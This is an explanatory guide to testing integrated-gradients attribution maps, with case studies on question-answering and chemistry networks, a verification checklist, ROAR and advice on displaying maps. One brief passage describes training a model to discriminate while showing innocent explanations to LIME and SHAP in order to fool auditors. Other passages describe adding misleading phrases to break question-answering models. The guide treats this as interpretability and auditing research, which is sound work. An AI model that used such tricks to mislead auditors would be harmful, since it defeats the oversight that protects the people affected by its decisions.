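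To test the other half of the hypothesis, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The subject often made no difference to the answer, as the low attributions suggested. But about a quarter of the answers changed, so a reader could not have assumed this of any particular question.

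The researchers also found that the model kept more than half of its original accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. But it kept 44.3% with no words at all, because it could often guess the answer from the photograph, so the word "color" may have added only a little.

### Answers that depend on the order of a table

The second model in the study answered questions about tables by choosing a series of operations, much like those in a database query. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", one of its operations was to take the first row. The attributions showed that the word "gold" had triggered this choice. The answer was right only because the table happened to list the nations in order of gold medals.

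This suggested that the model relied on the order of rows, which should not affect the answer to such a question. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the model on altered versions of the tables, and its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

They also repeated the experiment with added phrases. Each phrase built from words that the attributions had singled out reduced accuracy to between 10% and 23.5%, depending on the phrase and whether it came before or after the question. With the control phrases "please answer" and "do you know", accuracy stayed between 29.5% and 32.3%. The combined figures, 3.3% and 27.1%, exaggerate the contrast because the researchers used four phrases built from those words but only two controls.

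For the third model, which answered questions about passages of text, they used attributions to predict how well an existing attack would work. The attack adds a misleading sentence to the passage. After studying 100 examples, they expected the attack to fail more often if the added sentence left out a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question. Across 1,000 attacks, the failure rate was 63% when such a word was missing and 40% otherwise. The attributions therefore helped to predict the model's behaviour, although many individual predictions would have been wrong.

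These models are far older than today's chatbots, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) reports the same weakness in another model that answers questions about images. Words such as "what", "many" and "how" again had high attributions, and adding phrases that contained such words changed the model's predictions. In one case, the word "many" changed the prediction from "yellow" to "1".

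### Molecules that should bind

In chemistry, attributions have helped expose both faulty networks and faulty data. Sundararajan and colleagues blamed their network's architecture for giving several atoms identical attributions. Consistent with this explanation, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that networks with two or more convolutional layers, which pass information between atoms, did not have the problem.

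McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, studied networks that predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein. Nobody fully knows the rules of binding, so the researchers invented 16 rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group", and labelled real molecules by them. For each rule, they balanced the data, with 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups present and absent, and trained two kinds of graph neural network.

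They also had to make the network give the baseline, a molecule with all its features set to zero, a neutral probability of 0.5. They did this by filling two thirds of every training batch with copies of the baseline, half labelled as binding and half as not binding. Someone examining a finished model cannot change its training in this way.

The table shows results for one of the two kinds of network. The classification score is the chance that the network ranks a binding molecule above a non-binding one. The attribution score is the chance that an atom named in the rule ranks above another atom in the same molecule, or below it if the atom belongs to a group that must be absent. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

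| Rule | Classification score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl ring | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl ring | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Fluoride, unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol | 0.999 | 0.67 |

The networks classified new molecules almost perfectly, but for the more complicated rules the attributions often fell on the wrong atoms. Either the networks had learned something other than the rule, or integrated gradients had misrepresented networks that had learned it. Matuszek and colleagues later showed that the second can happen, using error-free networks that they built by hand.

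McCloskey and colleagues tried to resolve this by editing molecules. One molecule satisfied the rule about the amine, ether and phenyl ring, and the network gave it a probability of 0.97. Several atoms outside the rule had high attributions. They altered those atoms and separated them from the amine with an extra carbon. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its probability was 0.20. In a molecule that satisfied the last rule in the table, they changed the double bond of a highlighted carbonyl group to a single bond, and the probability fell from 0.97 to 0.018.

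They found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution score. This shows that the networks had not fully learned those rules, despite near-perfect results on test molecules.

The successful edits are weaker evidence that integrated gradients had found the atoms the networks relied on. McCloskey and colleagues searched for edits that worked and don't report how many failed. They also had no controls like those in the experiments with questions. Editing atoms with low attributions would have provided such a control. Some edits also changed more than one thing. Turning a carbonyl's double bond into a single bond normally creates an alcohol, which is itself part of the rule, so the network may have reacted to the new alcohol rather than to the loss of the carbonyl.

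Such side effects are hard to avoid in chemistry. Deleting an atom can leave a molecule that could not exist, and the network may then respond to the impossible structure. McCloskey and colleagues therefore think a person has to check that each edit is plausible.

They also applied their approach to the hypothesis that a molecule binds to a real protein, ADRB2, if it has a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine group. They relabelled an existing collection of molecules by this rule, which gave 934 positives and 14,290 negatives, and trained a network on them. Its classification score was a perfect 1.0, but its attribution score was 0.11, far worse than guessing. The attribution maps consistently highlighted only the charged amine.

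This suggested that the network had found a shortcut and was ignoring the other parts of the rule. The researchers took a molecule to which the network gave a probability of 0.999 and changed it slightly so that it no longer satisfied the rule. The network still gave it a probability of 0.995.

McCloskey and colleagues recommend this procedure as a check on a dataset. If a network trained on a collection of molecules takes a shortcut even when the labels follow a known rule exactly, a network trained on real measurements of the same molecules may well take one too. The check cannot show whether the hypothesis about ADRB2 is correct, because the labels come from that hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis would require laboratory measurements of which molecules bind.

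## How to check an attribution before drawing a conclusion

The seven steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and few claims need all of them. Someone who only wants to know whether a model relies on a feature can write down the claim and go straight to the sixth step, which is to change the feature and run the model again. The steps in between are for people who want to use the attribution map itself as evidence or show it to others.

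### 1. Write down the claim and what would refute it

"The model looks at the lungs" is too vague to test, because no specific result would contradict it. A testable version is "blurring the lungs lowers the probability of pneumonia by at least 0.1 on most of the films that the model classifies as positive". It is best to choose the threshold before running the test, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit the claim.

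The evidence needed to check a claim depends on what it says. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim that appear in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, and that one feature matters more than another in the underlying phenomenon. They say no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong extra assumptions. Anyone who can run the model can test the two claims about the prediction by changing the feature. Testing the claim about the phenomenon requires evidence from outside the model, such as a study of patients, and none of the steps below can confirm it.

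It also matters whether the claim is about one input or many. TensorFlow's tutorial warns that integrated gradients gives feature importance for individual examples, not for a whole dataset. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* says the same and suggests aggregating attributions over the dataset. But averaging signed attributions can hide a model's reliance on a feature. A feature that adds 0.2 to the output on half of the inputs and subtracts 0.2 on the other half has an average attribution of 0. Averaging the absolute values as well would reveal that reliance.

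If you can't think of a result that would refute the claim, it's better to narrow it or drop it. A precise claim may still be false, but the later steps can show that.

### 2. State the output and choose a baseline

The first step is to write down which number the attributions explain, such as the probability of pneumonia or its logit. The second is to choose the baseline that matches the question. The last column of the table lists what each baseline fails to show.

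| Baseline | Question that the attributions address | What always gets zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Why does the output differ from that for a blank image? | Black pixels |
| Blurred copy of the input | What does fine detail add? | Areas that look the same when blurred |
| Median of every column in a table | Why does this applicant's score differ from a typical one? | Columns in which the applicant matches the median |
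| The same X-ray film without its corner marker | What does the marker add? | Everything except the marker |

The choice of baseline for an image should depend on the question being asked, and experts disagree about the best default. Sarpong and Commey say a zero baseline is almost always wrong and recommend a blurred or average image, while Cui and Fan prefer a black one.

When an explanation has problems, Google Cloud suggests trying median values as the baseline, then random values, then the minimum and maximum together, then another random baseline. It also advises users to consider a new baseline if the outputs for the input and the baseline differ by less than 0.05. That is sensible, because integrated gradients then has little difference to divide among the features. But people who try several baselines can easily stop at the one whose map they like best. It is safer to choose a baseline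 before seeing any maps and to report all the baselines you tried.

The model's output at the baseline also needs checking. If an X-ray model gives a black baseline image a 0.6 probability of pneumonia, the attributions for a film that scores 0.8 account for only the 0.2 difference.

Sometimes no baseline fits the question. An applicant who asks whether a slightly higher income would help needs to know how the model behaves near their current income, so it is better to run the model with the higher income than to compute an attribution.

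### 3. Compare the sum with the difference in output

By completeness, the attributions should sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Captum can calculate how far the sum is from this difference, but doesn't by default. The error matters relative to the difference, so an error of 0.04 is small if the difference is 0.75 but serious if the difference is 0.06.

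If the gap is too large, double the number of integration steps and try again. TensorFlow's tutorial uses 240 steps for its fireboat image and 55 for its panda, and says that an accurate result can take thousands. Errors in individual features can cancel in the sum, so also check that the map itself has stopped changing, for example by comparing it with one made with many more steps. Sarpong and Commey's sample report checks 200 steps against 2,000.

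If the gap stays large however many steps you use, the program probably has a mistake. It may be computing attributions for one class but checking their sum against the output for another. It may also have left on dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training.

A small gap shows only that the arithmetic is right. For example, the lender's chart has no gap, even though it shows income raising a score of 0.

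### 4. Repeat with other baselines and retrained models

Computing the map again with two or three other baselines that could also fit the question helps show whether a bright region depends on the choice of baseline. If the region is bright with only one baseline, any report of the result should name that baseline and should not use the map to argue that the model relies on the region. If the region is bright with all of them, the choice of baseline probably doesn't explain it, but the map can still be wrong for other reasons.

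A region that gets little attribution with every baseline may be close in colour to all of them. Black and very dark grey baselines, for example, both give a black cat almost no attribution. Google Cloud suggests using a black and a white image together, which helps because no pixel can match both. The combined attributions then explain the difference between the model's output for the input image and its average output for the two baselines.

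When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend ruling out the ordinary reasons first. The first things to check are whether both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The next are whether they use the same baseline, treat missing features the same way, and each had enough steps or samples. If they still disagree, the disagreement is worth reporting.

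Retraining takes much more computation than changing the baseline, and an auditor interested in only one model can skip it. It matters when the claim is about more than one model, such as "networks trained on these films learn to use the marker". An auditor can test such a claim by training several copies that differ only in their random seed. Woerl and colleagues found that the maps of such copies can differ more than they agree, so a pattern that appears in only one copy may be due to chance. If it appears in all of them, it probably comes from the data or the network's design, but it may still have nothing to do with the disease.

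### 5. Run the randomisation check

One way to check an attribution map is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones and redraw the map, using the same program that draws the maps people will see. If the map hardly changes, it is not evidence of what the network learned. The test should also compare the signed attributions, because integrated gradients can pass with signed values and fail with absolute values.

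Another version, which takes more compute, shuffles the training labels instead of replacing the weights. A developer trains a new network on the shuffled labels and compares its maps with the originals. Sarpong and Commey call both checks "necessary, not sufficient". A map that passes can still highlight the wrong features, though "necessary" is slightly too strong when only some of the layers are random.

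### 6. Change the feature and run the model again

Take a few hundred inputs, change the feature in each, leave everything else alone and record how the output changes. Several precautions make the result easier to interpret:

- Make a similar change somewhere irrelevant as a control. If covering any corner of a film changes the output by 0.05, a change of 0.05 from covering the marker says nothing about the marker.
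- Try more than one replacement. A black rectangle, a blurred patch and a patch of nearby background can affect a network differently.
- Add the feature to inputs that lack it, as well as removing it from inputs that have it.
- Look at the individual changes. A small average can hide a few large changes, and positive and negative changes can cancel.

If the output changes no more than it does with the control, the test gives no evidence that the model relies on the feature for these inputs, however bright the feature is on the map. If the output changes clearly more, the model relies on the feature for these inputs, but it might not for others, and the feature might still be unrelated to the disease.

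When an input contains the same information twice, removing only one copy can make the model's reliance on it look smaller than it is. If a model outputs the larger of two features and both equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. If the hospital's name appears in two places on a film, the test should cover both.

This step comes late in the list because making realistic changes takes human effort, but it needs little computation. Testing 200 films takes 400 runs of the model. Drawing maps for the same films with 50 integration steps each takes 10,000 gradient calculations, each slower than a plain run.

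### Why running the model often works better than a map

Bilodeau and colleagues draw the same lesson from their impossibility theorem. They advise people to define their task precisely and then look for a method that addresses it directly, such as evaluating the model many times. They also prove how well repeated evaluation works for one task.

Suppose a user wants to know whether moving a feature within a range of width δ can change the output by ε or more, and the output never changes faster than L times the feature. The output then can't jump up and straight back down. Around the point where the change reaches ε, it must differ from its original value for a distance of at least ε/L on either side. If that whole stretch lies inside the range, a randomly chosen point falls in it with a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ). The chance that n random points detect the change is therefore at least

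1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If the model ignores the feature, changing it never changes the output, so the test gives no false alarms. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, the test has at least a 40% chance of detecting a change at each point, and at least a 92% chance with five points.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change independently. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same values of ε, δ and L, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity (the true positive rate). Someone who only wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears can cover all ten pixels at once, which takes one extra run per image. The formal guarantee also requires knowing L, which people rarely know for a trained network.

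Maps can still help people decide what to test. Nobody can try every combination of regions in a film with a million pixels, and a map may draw attention to a marker the developer had not noticed. But a region that the developer suspects for another reason is still worth testing, even if it is dark on the map.

### Why deleting pixels can mislead

Many researchers judge attribution maps by deleting the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the model's accuracy falls. But a picture with many deleted pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the picture is strange rather than because important information is missing.

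Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

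The problem is smaller when the change is small. Covering a marker on 1% of a film leaves the rest intact, although a hard-edged black box may still look like a foreign object to the network. Sarpong and Commey suggest using a generative model to fill the gap realistically, but then someone has to check the generative model too.

Unrealistic changes also make it easier to deceive an auditor. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey describe, showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real data and still get innocent-looking explanations from LIME and SHAP. Both methods test the model on unrealistic inputs, where it behaves differently. The same trick could fool an auditor whose edits are obviously artificial.

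### What retraining tests add

To separate lost information from strange pictures, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each picture, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
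4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those for pixels chosen at random and by an edge detector.

A method does well if accuracy falls sharply. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks to compare 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, with five networks at each of five percentages.

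Integrated gradients, with a black baseline and 25 steps, did no better than a random choice of pixels, and neither did the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad with squared values and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the maps, did far better. Both combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each picture. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small colour photographs, where accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked by integrated gradients were gone.

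The shape of the maps partly explains these poor results. Integrated gradients scatters its brightest pixels, and when single pixels are deleted, their neighbours still show much the same thing. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs, neither of which used information about any network. With half of the pixels deleted, retrained networks were 71% accurate if the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% accurate if they formed a single random rectangle. With 90% deleted, the figures were 62% and 5%.

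They then blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems.

An example from their proof shows how a map unrelated to the model can get a better result than a correct one. Suppose we toss two coins and the label is the result of the first. A map that correctly marks the coin each model uses will sometimes mark the second, and deleting the second coin leaves the label easy to predict. A map that always marks the first coin gets a better result, because deleting that coin always removes the information about the label. But this map is the same for every model, so we can't use it to tell which coin a model uses.

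*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on generating better baselines, points out that ROAR also differs from a deletion test because it measures a series of new models instead of the given one. Its results therefore indicate more about which features matter in the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models stayed accurate until they began removing the informative features. All 16 features shared the same noise, so the 12 were suppressor variables, and the original model did rely on them. The deletion test's result was therefore correct for that model, although Hooker and colleagues regard the early fall in accuracy as a mistake by the test. ROAR correctly showed that a new model could do without the 12.

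ROAR is mainly useful to researchers who compare attribution methods across a dataset, and they should include blurred and random maps in the comparison. It can rarely settle a claim about one model.

### 7. Plant a known shortcut or retrain without the feature

These tests are worth the expense when a wrong conclusion could do serious harm.

A developer can test whether the maps would reveal a shortcut by planting one. The developer trains a copy of the model on data in which, for example, a small symbol appears only on films with pneumonia. After confirming that adding and removing the symbol changes the output, the developer checks whether the map highlights it. If the map doesn't highlight the symbol, a dark region on this model's maps is no evidence that the region is harmless. If it does, the maps can reveal a strong, simple shortcut of that kind but may miss a weaker one. Sarpong and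 Commey warn that the planted shortcut must resemble the flaw the developer is looking for.

A developer can test whether a model needs a feature by training a new one without it. Suppose the developer crops the markers from every film and retrains. If accuracy falls at the hospital that supplied the films but not elsewhere, the marker was probably a shortcut. If accuracy stays the same everywhere, the task doesn't require the marker, but the original model may still rely on it.

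### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. A white letter in one corner of each X-ray marks the left or right side of the body. The attribution map for one X-ray highlights this marker, and a developer suspects that the network recognizes certain hospitals by their markers. She writes down the claim that covering the marker changes the estimated probability by at least 0.05 on average.

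She computes the attributions with two baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Output for the film | Difference | Marker's attribution | Marker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Blurred copy | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5% |

In both rows, the pixel attributions add up to within 0.01 of the difference, so neither share is a calculation error. With a black baseline, the method averages over very dark copies of the film, in which the white letter may be almost the only thing visible. The blurred copy still shows the letter as a pale smudge, so the marker gets credit only for becoming sharper. Neither share measures what would happen if the marker were absent.

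She therefore covers the marker on 200 films with background from next to it. The probability changes by 0.01 on average, ignoring signs, the same as when she covers an equal area in another corner, so her claim fails.

An average change of 0.01 over 200 films could also mean that four films changed by 0.5 each and the rest not at all, so she looks at the individual films. The largest change is 0.04, and no film crosses the threshold for a positive result. If covering the marker changed the result on 1.5% of such films, a random sample of 200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one whose result changed, so the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

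| Sentence | May she write it? |
|---|---|
| "Covering the marker on 200 films changed the probability by 0.01 on average and 0.04 at most." | Yes. |
| "The marker received 40% of the difference in output with a black baseline and 5% with a blurred one." | Yes, if she makes clear that this is for one film. |
| "The network gets 40% of its diagnosis from the marker." | No. The share depends on the baseline, and covering the marker hardly changes the output. |
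| "The network ignores the marker." | No. She covered markers but did not swap them for those of another hospital. |
| "The network bases its diagnosis on the lungs." | No. She did not change the lungs. |
| "The network will work at other hospitals." | No. She would have to test it on their films. |

The next test is to swap the markers. Covering a marker would have little effect if the network treats a film without a marker like one with its usual marker, but another hospital's marker could still raise the probability. If swapping changed the output by 0.15 and a control changed it by 0.01, she could write that the network relies on the style of the marker for these films.

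### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They describe it as their own proposal, not a community standard. The last column below shows the checklist filled in for the invented X-ray study.

| What to report | X-ray example (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1. The model, its training and the output explained | Pneumonia network; probability of pneumonia for one film |
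| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the program draws the map | Pixels, with signed attributions added up over the marker |
| 3. The baseline | Black image; blurred copy |
| 4. What it means for a feature to be absent | The pixel has its baseline value |
| 5. The path or sampling method | Straight line, 200 steps |
| 6. The axioms that the method satisfies | Completeness and the others for integrated gradients |
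| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Sum within 0.01 of the difference; no random seed |
| 8. The result of a randomisation check | Signed attributions unrelated to the originals after randomising |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability | Average change of 0.01 when covering the marker; largest change in the map under slight noise |
| 10. Known problems that may apply | Black pixels get zero with a black baseline; dimmed films are unlike real ones |

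The checklist would have improved several of the studies that rely on maps, since some don't state the baseline. But it is designed to describe an attribution, and none of its ten items covers what researchers conclude from the map or what would refute that conclusion. Someone could fill in every item correctly and still write that the network gets 40% of its diagnosis from the marker.

The sample report for integrated gradients has the same weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe a photograph classifier with a blurred baseline and an insertion score of 0.74, but they give no score for a random ranking of the pixels, so the reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. They also leave out how the map was drawn, although their second item asks for it.

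Software documentation covers fewer points, but some of it is clearer about what users can conclude. Google Cloud warns that attributions can't reveal fundamental relationships in the data and can't show on their own whether a model is fair or of good quality. On the same page, it also claims that an attribution shows that the model "is or is not using the feature", which is too strong, as the black cat and the lender's chart show.

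TensorFlow's tutorial adds that integrated gradients does not explain interactions between features. Captum's page on the method lists no limits on interpretation and recommends it for "feature or rule extraction", among other uses. Captum's *attribution algorithms* page offers two measures, infidelity and sensitivity, of how trustworthy an explanation is. Infidelity compares the attributions with the actual changes in output when the input changes at random. Sensitivity measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Infidelity is closest to an intervention test, but the result depends on which random changes the user chooses.

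### Showing maps to decision makers

A doctor or loan officer usually can't run these checks, so whoever designs the display should make it harder to misread. Much of the advice below comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. Their tests with ophthalmologists covered only clipping and outlines, and measured only what the ophthalmologists preferred.

- Scale: use the same brightness scale for every case, or print the model's output beside the map, so that weak attributions don't look strong. This advice is untested. The ophthalmologists preferred unclipped maps to heavily clipped ones. A slider would let users adjust the clipping, which is also untested.
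- Sign: use different colours for positive and negative attributions, and explain them on the display. This is untested.
- Labels: state the baseline, the class that the map explains and the model's score for that class. This is untested.
- A switch: let users turn the map off with one click to see the original image. This is untested. Outlines are an alternative, which the ophthalmologists preferred to clipped maps.
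- Training: show users examples of known failures before they rely on maps at work. This is untested in the form described below.

Outlines need care because the program that draws them leaves out some attributions. It groups neighbouring pixels that have attributions, ranks the groups by total attribution, keeps the highest-ranked and draws a line around each. It also fills small holes and removes isolated specks. In an eye photograph, a speck may be a real lesion, and a network may rely on a fine texture that looks like noise. When the ophthalmologists preferred the clipped map to the outlines, they said in 31 of 36 cases that the outlines had missed something important. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a separate control for this clean-up, so users can see what it removes. Google Cloud draws outlines by default and warns that the outlines are not ranked and may span several objects.

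An organization could train people on sensible-looking maps of wrong predictions, maps from a network with a planted shortcut, and maps from a network with random weights. Trainees would judge each map before seeing the answer. Kares and colleagues' study suggests that a short introduction is probably not enough, but practice seemed to help the doctors who used heat maps in Sayres and colleagues' study.

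An organization can also test its own display on cases where it knows the right answers. It could show some staff the predictions alone and others the predictions with maps, then count separately how often each group accepts wrong predictions and rejects correct ones. Each group would need to judge nearly 400 wrong predictions for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong predictions that people accept. The number needed is higher if each person judges many of them.
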